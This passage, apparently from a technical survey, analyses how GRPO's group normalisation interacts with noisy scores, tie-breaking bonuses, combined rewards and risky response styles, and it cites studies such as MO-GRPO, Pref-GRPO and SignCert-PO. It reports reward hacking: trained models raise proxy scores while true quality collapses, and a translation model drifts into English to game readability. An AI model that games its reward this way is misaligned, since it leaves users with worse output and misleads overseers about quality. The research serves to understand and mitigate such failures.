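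The list still receives a larger average advantage than the better advice when the group is larger. Suppose half of the policy's answers to the first prompt contain the better advice and half of its answers to the second contain a list. In pairs, the average advantage is 0.09 for the better advice and 0.42 for the list. Each is half the figure in the table, because half of all pairs contain two responses of the same kind. In a very large group, the averages are 0.16 and 0.71, and the ratio is still more than 4. The standard deviation of a large group includes the noise, so dividing by it still scales each gap relative to the noise.

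A larger group also makes the sign of a single response's advantage only slightly more reliable. An answer with the better advice gets a positive advantage in 55% of pairs and in 57% of very large groups. A large group gives an accurate average to compare with, but the response's own score still contains error. Larger groups help because the update is averaged over more responses, so more of the errors cancel.

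Scoring each response several times reduces random errors. Four independent readings halve τ, which raises the expected advantage of the better advice in a mixed pair from 0.19 to 0.36. The list's expected advantage also rises, from 0.84 to 0.995, because averaging removes errors that vary between readings but leaves a consistent quirk in place, with less noise to mask it.

### Ties that a minor reward decides

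Thurstone's law applies to judgements in which the observer cannot declare a tie, but right-or-wrong rewards often tie. If a developer adds a minor reward, it breaks those ties, and the resulting difference affects training as much as a difference in correctness would.

Suppose a correct answer gets 1 point and every answer gets a brevity bonus of between 0 and 0.01, depending on its length. If the policy is right 90% of the time, then in groups of two, both answers are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. In these 82% of pairs, only the bonus differs, so the shorter answer gets an advantage of +1 and the longer gets −1, even though the bonus is worth at most a hundredth of a correct answer. Correctness decides the other 18%, where the advantages are also ±1.

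Larger groups tie less often on correctness. The table shows how often the bonus alone sets the advantages.

| Policy's success rate | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 82% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the bonus has little effect. With one wrong answer in eight, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the full bonus changes an advantage by at most 0.03. Groups of eight therefore cut the bonus's influence roughly in half at a success rate of 90%, but hardly reduce it at 99%.

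The bonus can even make the update penalize correct answers. For simplicity, suppose that half of all answers, right or wrong, are short enough to earn the full 0.01 and the rest earn nothing. The average total reward is 0.905, so every correct answer scores above average. In groups of two, though, a long correct answer is paired with a short correct one 45% of the time and scores lower, and with a wrong one 10% of the time and scores higher. Its average advantage is therefore −0.35. That average is −0.42 in groups of four, −0.22 in groups of eight and +0.07 in groups of sixteen, and it approaches +0.32 as the group grows.

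A developer might welcome some of this, since the bonus is meant to favour the shorter of two correct answers. But most pairs reward brevity as strongly as any pair rewards correctness, regardless of whether later problems need longer working. Centring alone keeps the intended proportions, because the largest possible advantage from brevity in a pair is 0.005, while a correct answer paired with a wrong one gets about 0.5.

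### Several rewards in one sum

Developers often score responses on several qualities, such as correctness and brevity, then add the scores and normalise the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) worked out in *MO-GRPO* which reward then controls the advantages. For uncorrelated rewards and a large group, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. In their example, rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98. In a group of two, the response that is better on the first reward would have the higher total 56% of the time, and the response that is better on the second would have it 94% of the time.

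A reward may vary a lot because it measures something important, has a wide scale or is noisy. To isolate noise, Ichihara and colleagues set up a task with 50 possible actions and three rewards. All three depended on an action's underlying value, but their noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second was also negatively correlated with the first. With groups of eight, GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. Removing the division does not help here because the noisiest reward already dominates the sum.

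Their translation experiment shows this effect in text. They trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, using one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more within groups. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote simple English instead of Japanese. A separate judge preferred its output to the untrained model's only 36% of the time.

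MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately within the group, then adds the results. With this method, the Llama model ended with an accuracy of 0.66 and a readability of 0.69, and the judge preferred its output to the untrained model's 69% of the time. GRPO did less damage with two other models, where the judge preferred its output 66% and 53% of the time, but it preferred MO-GRPO's output 77% and 89% of the time.

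Separate normalisation also handles rewards that offset each other. Suppose one translation scores 0.90 for accuracy and 0.20 for readability, and another scores 0.30 and 0.79. The totals are 1.10 and 1.09, so GRPO gives the first +1 and the second −1 for a difference of 0.01. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that when rewards move in opposite directions, the standard deviation of their sum shrinks, and dividing by it amplifies noise. With separate normalisation, each translation gets +1 on one reward and −1 on the other, so both total zero.

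But giving every reward equal weight discards any weighting the developer chose on purpose. In the brevity example, a long correct answer paired with a short wrong one would get +1 for correctness and −1 for brevity. Its advantage would be zero, so the pair would not train the policy to answer correctly.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by applying the weights after normalising each reward separately. It also rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding rewards doesn't inflate them. If brevity has a weight of 0.01, the shorter of two correct answers gets +0.01 before rescaling. When 18% of pairs differ in correctness, rescaling multiplies every advantage by about 2.4, so the advantage is about 0.02 for brevity in a tied pair and about 2.4 for correctness in a mixed one. This protects against the tie-break problem as long as the batch contains enough groups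 whose responses differ in correctness.

The original argument for normalising each reward separately starts with groups of two. If a task has two right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages to a pair of responses that differ on one reward as to a pair in which one response scores higher on both. Separate normalisation gives the second pair twice the advantages of the first. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that in groups of three or more, GRPO depends only on the weighted total of the rewards and discards how a response trades one reward against another.

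One of the examples in *GDPO* is wrong, however. In it, three responses score 1, 1, 0 on the first reward and 0, 0, 1 on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives zero advantages. *GDPO* states that normalising each reward separately gives non-zero advantages. But the normalised values are +0.71, +0.71, −1.41 for the first reward and −0.71, −0.71, +1.41 for the second, so they sum to zero for each response unless the rewards have different weights.

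GDPO's training gains over GRPO were modest but consistent on a tool-calling task, where a model must call external programs in a fixed format. Liu, Dong and colleagues used groups of four and averaged five runs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy when trained with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its outputs had the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and the share of correctly formatted outputs fell to 0%. They attribute this to instability. Another possible reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so format contributed little to the update without the division. When responses in a group tie on correctness, the division amplifies their differences in format to full strength, which may be how the model learned the format.

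A second experiment, on mathematics with groups of sixteen, used one reward for correctness and another for keeping the answer under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. With GRPO, this is partly because the division cancels the weight whenever all the responses in a group tie on correctness. But GDPO keeps the weight and was almost as insensitive to it, so there must be another cause. Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest that it is the difference in difficulty, since brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics.

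Changing the reward itself, so that only correct answers could earn the length reward, worked better. Accuracy on AIME, a competition mathematics benchmark, rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO. More answers broke the length limit, 12% instead of 0.2% with GDPO and 29% instead of 2% with GRPO. Under this rule, a short wrong answer can't get a higher reward than a long wrong one, but when every answer is correct, length still determines all the advantages under GRPO.

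### Illusory advantages in image generation

Near-ties also occur with a single reward when the responses resemble one another. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. Reward models gave similar images almost the same score, and normalisation amplified the small differences into what they call an *illusory advantage*.

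The scores rose throughout training while the images got worse. With the reward model HPSv2, the images became heavily oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With another, UnifiedReward, they drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. Like the quirk in the bulleted-list example, oversaturation and darkness add a small but consistent amount to the score.

Their remedy replaces the score with a win rate. A judge model compares every pair of images in the group, and the reward for an image is the share of its comparisons that it wins. GRPO then normalises the win rates as usual. On UniGenBench, the paper's own test of how well images match detailed prompts, the results were:

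| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 61.3 |
| GRPO with HPSv2 scores | 58.8 |
| GRPO with UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 |
| GRPO with win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 |
| GRPO with win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 |

The fourth row is a control that keeps the scorer and changes only the form of the reward. It greatly reduced the dark drift, and Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the main source of stability. But the control accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 benchmark points gained over using the scores directly. Most of the improvement came with the new judge, which looks at two images together. A later section covers how the format of a comparison affects its accuracy.

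Win rates also don't stop normalisation from amplifying small differences. When scores put eight images in strict order, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh, however similar the images are, so after normalisation the advantages of neighbouring images are always 0.44 apart. Win rates do limit outliers, because the top image gets an advantage of 1.53, when its raw score could have earned it as much as 2.65. In a group of two, win rates from the same scorer give the same advantages as raw scores, because GRPO already keeps only the order.

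The method tolerated random mistakes well. Flipping each verdict with a probability of 10% lowered the benchmark score from 69.5 to 67.9. The drop was possibly small because random errors weaken the training signal but, unlike a consistent preference for dark images, do not change its direction. If a verdict is wrong with probability e, independently of the images, the expected advantage in a pair is multiplied by 1 − 2e, which is 0.8 here.

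### When dividing by the standard deviation does no harm

On one view, normalisation is harmless if the rewards are accurate. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model of quality plus noise to determine when this is true. The variance of the rewards in a group is roughly the variance of the true qualities plus the noise variance, τ². Dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt the same total variance, however much of it is noise.

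For example, a scorer's errors might have a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of two prompts, while response quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the first and 0.03 on the second. Noise then makes up 10% of the variance in rewards on the first prompt and 92% on the second. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives the prompts equal weight, so noise makes up 51% of the variance in the advantages overall. Centring alone gives the second prompt much less weight, so the share of noise is 18%.

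Li and colleagues tested this with groups of eight. They used a Bradley–Terry reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. Removing the division raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with fixed reference answers, and raised the win rate from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative-writing benchmark. It also raised the AlpacaEval result by 5.3 and 3.5 points for two rewards that combined quality with a measure of diversity.

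On mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made almost no difference. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 23.4% accuracy over four competition benchmarks with it and 23.5% without it. The chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts was 53.4% in both cases. Li and colleagues explain that the checker makes no errors, so there is no noise for the division to amplify. When every answer in a group is right, the answers also tie exactly and get zero advantages, whereas a reward model would have given them slightly different scores.

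These results support the view for a single right-or-wrong reward from a reliable checker, but not for every accurate reward. In the brevity example, the program measures both correctness and length without error, yet the bonus still determines which response scores higher in 82% of pairs. Division is harmless only when the scores contain little noise and small differences between them warrant a full-sized update.

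### Advantages with the wrong sign

Centring also has weaknesses, because an error in one score affects the whole group. Suppose one response in a group of G mistakenly gets a high score and the rest score 0. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO then gives each of the others an advantage of −1/√(G − 1), however large the mistake. This penalty shrinks as the group grows, from −0.58 in a group of four to −0.38 in a group of eight and −0.26 in a group of sixteen. By the same formula, it is −1 in a pair.

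Reducing the weight of the suspicious response after normalisation doesn't fix this, because the others keep their negative advantages. Tian and colleagues instead score each response in two ways, treat disagreement between the scores as a sign of unreliability, and give unreliable responses less weight in both the group's baseline and the update. On medical questions, this raised the score given by an independent judge from 0.27 to 0.32.

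The error in a response's own score can also reverse its sign. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how small a change to the reward model would be enough. A reward model typically converts a response into a list of numbers, h, and then computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. With centring alone, the smallest change in the weights that flips the sign of response j has size

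|Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

where h̄ is the group's average of h and the double bars denote distance. An advantage is fragile if it is small, or if the response lies far from the others in the reward model's internal description. In a group of two, the formula reduces to the gap between the scores divided by the distance between the responses. A gap of 0.1 is therefore solid between two near-copies and fragile between two very different answers, while GRPO gives ±1 in both cases.

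Ono and colleagues used a large reward model, or a language-model judge, as a stand-in for true quality, trained a smaller reward model on its preferences, and optimised the policy against the smaller model. Under Dr. GRPO, the share of advantages with the wrong sign grew during training. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's accuracy on the policy's responses fell toward 50%, and its scores kept rising while true quality collapsed. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so removing that division is not enough to prevent this.

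Their method, SignCert-PO, shrinks the fragile advantages and reverses the most fragile ones. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with it wrote summaries that beat human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 21% for Dr. GRPO and 16% for the starting policy. On the same task, it had no advantage over Dr. GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family (66% against 67%) and almost none with a 3-billion-parameter model (91% against 90%). The gains were largest with small reward models, which Ono and colleagues suggest become inaccurate sooner.

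Ono and colleagues also compared training outcomes across group sizes, holding the total number of responses per step constant. The other studies provide less evidence on this. Li and colleagues used eight responses throughout. Wang, Li and colleagues varied the group size only to time the judge, which took 7 seconds per step with eight images and 22 with sixteen. Liu, Dong and colleagues counted how many distinct advantages different group sizes produce, but trained with a single size on each task. Ichihara and colleagues report that MO-GRPO still avoided reward hacking with a small sample.

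| Method | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| SignCert-PO | 55% | 60% | 57% |

The differences between group sizes are no larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 5 points for Dr. GRPO with eight responses per group. Increasing the group from four responses to sixteen did not visibly reduce reward hacking. This fits the earlier calculation, in which even a very large group barely increased how often a single response's advantage had the correct sign.

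## Winning often versus scoring high on average

A style of response can win most of its comparisons and still have the lower average score if it loses by large margins. GRPO favours the style that wins more often in groups of two, and the style with the higher average in very large groups. With graded rewards, the group size therefore affects how much risk the policy learns to take.

The previous section treated chance as an error in the score, but here the score is accurate and the outcome itself depends on chance. For example, a coding agent might run the same clean-up command in two attempts, freeing some disk space in one and deleting a user's files in the other.

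The objectives that Vojnovic and Yun derived for GRPO also hold for rewards that vary in this way. In groups of two, a response's expected advantage is its probability of winning minus its probability of losing. In very large groups, it is the number of standard deviations by which the response's average reward exceeds the policy's average reward.

If each response's score is fixed, the highest-scoring response has the highest average and also wins most often. When two styles compete only with each other and their scores vary symmetrically around their averages, like the normal errors in the previous section, the style with the higher average also wins more than half the time. Win rate and average score can rank styles differently when outcomes are lopsided, with many small wins and a few large losses, or the reverse.

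### A safe style and a bold style

Suppose a safe style always scores 1, while a bold style scores 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4. The policy uses each style for half of its responses, and each bold response's score is independent of the others'.

In a group of two, a safe response is paired with another safe response half the time, and they tie. Otherwise it is paired with a bold one, which it beats with probability 0.6. The safe response's expected advantage is therefore 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = +0.10, so the update makes the safe style more common. The bold style wins by 9 points and loses by only 1, but its advantages for those outcomes are +1 and −1.

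A third response lets the size of the win count for something. If the scores are 0, 1 and 10, the advantages are −0.82, −0.59 and +1.41, so the safe response now loses nearly as much as the failed bold one. Averaging over all possible groups gives the safe style these expected advantages:

| | G = 2 | G = 3 | G = 4 | G = 5 | G = 8 | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.01 | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
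| Centring only | −0.75 | −1.00 | −1.13 | −1.20 | −1.31 | −1.50 |

GRPO favours the safe style in groups of up to four and the bold style in larger groups. Centring alone favours the bold style at every group size.

The crossover depends on how common each style is. If only one response in ten is bold, GRPO still favours the safe style in groups of eight, and the bold style's average advantage is −0.17. A lone bold response among safe ones gets an advantage of +√(G − 1) when it succeeds and −√(G − 1) when it fails. It fails more often than it succeeds, so its average advantage is negative in a group of any size. GRPO can favour the bold style only when some groups contain two or more bold responses. A bold style that starts out rare therefore tends to disappear, even though it scores four times as much on average.

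### Rare severe failures

Suppose a steady style always scores 1, while a reckless style scores 1.1 in 95% of attempts and −100 in the other 5%. The reckless style averages −3.96, but in a group of two it beats a steady response 95% of the time, so GRPO favours it. The table gives the reckless style's expected advantage when the two styles are equally common.

| | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | Very large group |
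|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups without a severe failure | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 20% | 0% |
| Expected advantage of the reckless style | +0.45 | +0.69 | +0.69 | +0.56 | +0.06 | −0.16 |

GRPO favours the reckless style until the group holds just under 80 responses. When a group contains no severe failure, dividing by the standard deviation turns the 0.1 gap into a full-sized update toward recklessness. When one response in a group of eight fails severely, the other seven get almost equal positive advantages, so the successful reckless responses gain about as much as the steady ones.

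Increasing the group from two to eight makes the problem worse, because fewer groups end in a tie. A larger penalty doesn't help either. If the failure scored −1,000,000 instead of −100, the advantages in these groups would hardly change, and in groups of two not at all. When failures are rarer, the group must be far larger to correct the problem. If the reckless style failed once in a thousand attempts and each failure lost 10,000 points, GRPO would favour that style until the group held more than 7,000 responses.

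Centring alone pushes in the right direction on average at every group size, and in pairs the average for the reckless style is −1.24. But that average combines many small pushes toward recklessness with an occasional very large push away from it. With 128 prompts per step and eight responses to each, a failure that happens once in 10,000 responses would appear in about 10% of steps. Until it appears, centring also favours the reckless style.

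These calculations assume that reckless responses look the same whether they turn out well or badly, so the policy can't predict which will fail. If the failures shared a recognisable feature, such as a particular command, the policy could learn to avoid that command, because every response containing it would get a large negative advantage.

### Tournaments in economics

Economists have compared paying workers for their output with paying them for their rank. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1979) modelled two workers whose output is the sum of skill, μ, and luck. The one who produces more gets a prize W₁ and the other gets W₂, whatever the margin. Each worker invests in skill up to the point where

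(W₁ − W₂) · g(0) = C′(μ)

Here C′(μ) is the cost of a little more skill, and g(0) measures how much a little more skill raises the chance of winning. When luck matters more, g(0) is smaller, so the gap between the prizes has to be larger to have the same effect.

In Lazear and Rosen's model, the right prizes lead workers who are indifferent to risk to invest exactly as much as they would if the firm paid them for each unit produced. This holds for any number of contestants, so ignoring the margin of victory does not change how much they invest. But these workers can change only their average output. Lazear and Rosen leave aside the case in which workers can also affect the variance, and both examples above depend on that case.

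*Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) finds that contestants take too much risk and make little effort when they can choose both. Giving the top prize to the most moderate output instead could sustain low risk and high effort. By contrast, *Choosing Your Own Luck* (2025) finds that when contestants choose their effort and the distribution of their luck, giving all the prize money to the winner maximises expected effort under many kinds of cost.

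The closest parallel to training comes from evolutionary theory. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) studies players who inherit a gamble instead of choosing one. Players are randomly sorted into groups of m, and each draws an outcome from their gamble. The player with the highest outcome leaves m offspring with the same gamble, and the others leave none. Gambles that win more than their share become more common, much as group-relative training makes styles that get positive advantages more common.

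One might expect such contests to breed risk-takers, but Dekel and Scotchmer show that small groups don't generally do so. Two of their examples pit a gamble against a certain outcome of 1 in groups of two:

| Gamble | Average | Chance of beating a certain 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 with probability 2/3, otherwise 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 2.5 with probability 1/3, otherwise 0.25 | 1 | 33% |

Both gambles are riskier than the certain outcome and have the same average, but only one spreads. In pairs, types with frequent small gains have an advantage over types with rare large ones. In large groups, the winner usually has an exceptional outcome, so the types most likely to produce such outcomes take over.

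GRPO partly resembles these contests. In a group of two it is the same contest, with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. When one response succeeds and the rest fail equally, the successful one gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which grows with the group size G.

In larger groups, though, GRPO gives every response an advantage, and both very low and very high scores count. A trainer who kept only the best response from each group would favour the bold style in groups of three or more, instead of five or more. This would also favour the reckless style at every group size, because some reckless response nearly always scores 1.1 and no steady response can beat that. GRPO eventually penalises the reckless style in very large groups.

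The parallel also fails where the economics depends on strategy. Rtischev's *Risk-Bearing in a Winner-Take-All Contest* finds that contestants who start behind will accept gambles that lose money on average, which leads those ahead to gamble defensively. A language model's responses all come from one policy, and each is generated without information about the others' scores, so none can adjust its risk to being ahead or behind. The update only reinforces whatever happened to score well.

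Selection can produce a similar pattern without any strategy. De Vries and colleagues work out how pairwise comparison values a response whose reward is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the opponents' rewards are also normal, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the response does as well as one with a certain reward of

μ₀ + (μ − μ₀) · σ₀ / √(σ₀² + σ²)

The fraction shrinks as σ grows, so noise makes every response perform more like the average opponent. Pairwise comparison therefore penalises noise in above-average responses and rewards it in below-average ones. If opponents have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a response that averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 3 wins only as often as one that always scores 0.47, so it does worse than one that always scores 1. A response that averages −1.5 with the same noise does better than one that always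 scores −1.

De Vries and colleagues derive this formula for DPO and for their own rank-based method. Their finding that GRPO is risk-neutral applies only to the version that centres rewards without dividing by the group's standard deviation. With that division, the formula also applies to GRPO in groups of two.

One test of the prediction used a simple choice between options with random rewards. The best option averaged 10, and a distracting option averaged 0 but varied far more. As the variation grew, DPO and the rank-based method drifted toward choosing at random. GRPO kept choosing the best option, but only when the learning rate fell as the variation grew.

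### Should the size of a gap count?

These results count against small groups only if the average reward is meaningful, which is doubtful for many reward models. Suppose the scorer in the first example had recorded the bold style's successes as 2 instead of 10. The order of all the scores would be the same, but the bold style would average 0.8, and the safe style would have the higher average as well as the higher win rate. The safe style's win rate would still be 60%, because it depends only on the order of the scores. This supports training on ranks alone, as Choi and colleagues do.

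Ignoring magnitude also limits the damage from scoring errors. In a pair with a safe response, a mistaken score of 10 earns +1 instead of the +4.5 it would get from centring alone. In another test, de Vries and colleagues drew rewards from a distribution in which extreme values are common. GRPO became unstable and failed to find the best option, while the pairwise and rank-based methods remained stable. *ODRPO* (2026) treats graded scores as ordered levels so that outliers don't skew the advantages, and reports relative improvements of up to 3.3%.

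GRPO's normalisation gives only part of this protection, because one wrong score still changes the other responses' advantages. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) makes the same point.

The case for using only the order of scores is much weaker when the scores measure a real quantity, such as the money a trading agent loses or the number of records a failed database migration destroys. The gaps between these scores reflect real differences. An extreme value may be the most important fact in the data, but a rule that caps outliers would treat a real disaster like a typing error.

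Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove more generally, in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, that no algorithm given only which response won can always select the best available model. Improving a model usually means accepting losses on some prompts for gains on others, and the order of responses alone doesn't show how much each change matters. In their example, one model gains 100 points by avoiding a dangerous medical error, while another gains 0.2 points on each of two other prompts through slightly better spelling and style. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one.

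In the same example, with groups of two, GRPO gives advantages of ±1 on all three prompts, while centring gives ±50 on the medical prompt and ±0.1 on the others. GRPO therefore gives the medical prompt no extra weight, even though it matters more. Larger groups don't fix this, because GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their own standard deviation at every group size.

Whitfill and Slocum also question whether a reward model's scores can measure the size of an improvement. The Bradley–Terry model infers that size from how reliably people choose the improvement. Nearly everyone would choose a corrected spelling over an error and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would treat the two improvements as equal. GRPO also favors reliable differences, so it has the same weakness.

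Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, which their labellers reported took 6% to 10% longer than ordinary comparisons. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. This is partly to be expected, since the first model was trained on the same kind of label it was tested on. They also report gains on general benchmarks that score models by preference. The amounts were hypothetical, but they give the scale a meaning that a judge's mark out of ten lacks.

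### Medians instead of means

A median is less sensitive to outliers than a mean, which makes it a natural choice for small groups. Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, draws one extra response so that the group has an odd number, then sets

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − median(r)) / MAD(r)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a score from the median. The response at the median gets an advantage of zero, and the trainer leaves it out of the update.

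Kim wanted to prevent a single high score from pulling the mean up and turning other responses' advantages negative. Kim took the sign of each advantage in a sample of 128 responses as correct and counted how often the sign differed in small groups. The signs differed most often in groups of two and four, and using the median made this less common. Deliberately flipping signs during training lowered accuracy, by about 4% when 5% of the signs were wrong.

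Using the median raised accuracy most in the smallest groups. Across five combinations of model and mathematics dataset, the gain was 1.4 to 4.6 points in groups of two and 0.02 to 2.6 points in groups of eight. The largest gain was from 78.9% to 83.5%, in groups of two. For the same model and dataset, sampling one extra response without using the median gave only 79.7%. Kim lists four sampled responses for the 83.5% result in one place and three in another, so this comparison may not use the same number of responses on both sides.

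This method keeps an outlier from shifting the baseline much but doesn't limit the outlier's own advantage. For scores of 0, 1 and 10, the advantages are −1, 0 and +9. For scores of −100, 1 and 1.1, they are −1,010, 0 and +1. The median therefore suits the reckless style, where the extreme score is real, but would be dangerous if the −100 were a scoring error. Kim tested the method only on automatically checked mathematics and says it is unclear whether the gains carry over to noisier rewards.

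Right-or-wrong rewards create another difficulty when a group has an odd number of responses. More than half of them always have the same score, so the MAD is zero and the formula divides by whatever tiny constant the software adds. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyses subtracting the median without dividing by the MAD. The median is 0 on prompts the policy usually fails, so only correct responses affect the update, and 1 on prompts it usually solves, so only wrong responses do.

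### Choosing an attitude to risk

A trainer who trusts the scale of the rewards can stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a method for training robot-control models, does this so that a small reward for the quality of a movement keeps its intended size when every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails. Removing the division also makes the training risk-neutral.

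Other methods let the trainer set the attitude to risk directly. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the expected reward with an exponential measure, which leads to

Aᵢ = (1/β) · (exp(βrᵢ) / mean(exp(βr)) − 1)

When β is close to zero, this is ordinary centring. A large positive β pushes the policy toward the highest possible reward, and a large negative β pushes it away from the lowest.

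Jiang and colleagues use positive values of β because they want models to explore unusual solutions to mathematics problems. In a test with 100 options, the policy started near an option worth 0.6, while the best was worth 1. With ordinary training the policy stayed at 0.6, but with β of 4 or more it found the best option.

A negative β would discourage the reckless style even in groups of two. With β = −0.1, a reckless response paired with a steady one gets +0.05 when it succeeds and about −10 when it fails, for an average of −0.45. The same setting still favours the bold style of the first example, whose average advantage against a safe response is +1.39. This formula also limits the penalty for failure, since no advantage can fall below −(G − 1)/|β|, but the trainer can choose β to suit the failures that matter.

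Another approach optimises conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the lowest-scoring share of outcomes, for instance the lowest 5%. By that measure the reckless style scores −100 and the steady style scores 1. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that used CVaR instead of the average reward when training on human feedback.

Small groups are poorly suited to CVaR, because 5% of eight responses is less than half a response. The trainer needs to estimate the cut-off from many groups, and responses above it then contribute nothing to the update. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) identifies this need for many samples as a major obstacle and reduces it by adding a term based on the cut-offs.

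*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps running estimates of the cut-offs from one step to the next. It also combines questions into bundles, each with one answer per question, and adds up the right-or-wrong scores so that a bundle's total can take more than two values. The update gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring bundles and ignores the highest-scoring ones. The paper reports better results than GRPO on mathematics, code and problems with images, but the "risk" it targets is failure on hard questions. The method also gives every answer in a bundle the same advantage, so a correct answer in a low-scoring bundle gets the same negative advantage as the wrong ones.

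## Preferences added up over many pairs, and cycles among them

Training adds up the results of thousands of small comparisons. Each comparison is between responses sampled from the current policy, and every update changes how often the policy produces each response. Training can therefore favor a response early on and disfavor it later, and in some cases no response stays favored permanently.

### Borda scores and Condorcet winners

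Voting theory has two ways to pick a winner from pairwise results. A response's *Borda score* is its average win rate over all opponents, weighted by how often it meets each one. A *Condorcet winner* is a response that wins more often than it loses against each of the others.

Suppose a policy answers a question in one of three ways: concisely, in detail or vaguely. A judge prefers the concise answer to each of the others in 60% of comparisons, and the detailed answer to the vague one in 75%. The concise answer is the Condorcet winner. If the three answers are equally common, and a comparison between identical answers counts as half a win, the concise answer also has the highest Borda score. Now suppose the policy also gives a reworded copy of the vague answer, so that each of the four answers makes up a quarter of its output.

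| Answer | Borda score, three answers | Borda score, four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Detailed | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Vague (each copy) | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The detailed answer now leads, although it still loses to the concise one 60% of the time. It gains more from the extra copy because it beats vague answers by a wider margin.

Reward models have this weakness too. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates a theorem that training a reward model on people's choices with the Bradley–Terry loss effectively ranks responses by Borda score. Near-copies in the training data can therefore change which response scores highest, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that chatbot responses may often be very close to one another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes one remedy, which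 gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. Without it, GRPO trains on the distorted scores at any group size.

With two responses per group, GRPO also uses a Borda score, measured against the current policy. A response's expected advantage is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing, which equals twice this score minus 1. In the example with four answers, the expected advantage is +0.15 for the concise answer, +0.20 for the detailed one and −0.175 for each vague one. These values depend on the total share of vague answers, not on how many versions there are. The extra copy changed the order because it raised that share from a third to a half.

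### Why the Condorcet winner still takes over

The detailed answer's lead depends on having vague answers to beat, and training removes them. To see where this leads, take an idealised exact update, which averages over all possible pairs and multiplies each response's probability by 1 + ηĀ(y). Here η is a small step size and Ā(y) is the expected advantage:

Ā(y) = Σ π(y′) · M(y, y′)

The sum runs over all responses y′, and M(y, y′) is the probability that y beats y′ minus the probability that it loses.

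If y beats y′ by some margin, y′ loses to y by the same margin, so M(y′, y) = −M(y, y′). When we average Ā over the policy, these terms cancel in pairs and the average is zero, which means that a policy competing against itself wins exactly as often as it loses. Game theorists call this a symmetric zero-sum contest.

A Condorcet winner has a positive margin against every other response, so its expected advantage is positive as long as the policy produces anything else. Its probability under the policy therefore grows at every exact update and approaches 1, even when another response has a higher Borda score.

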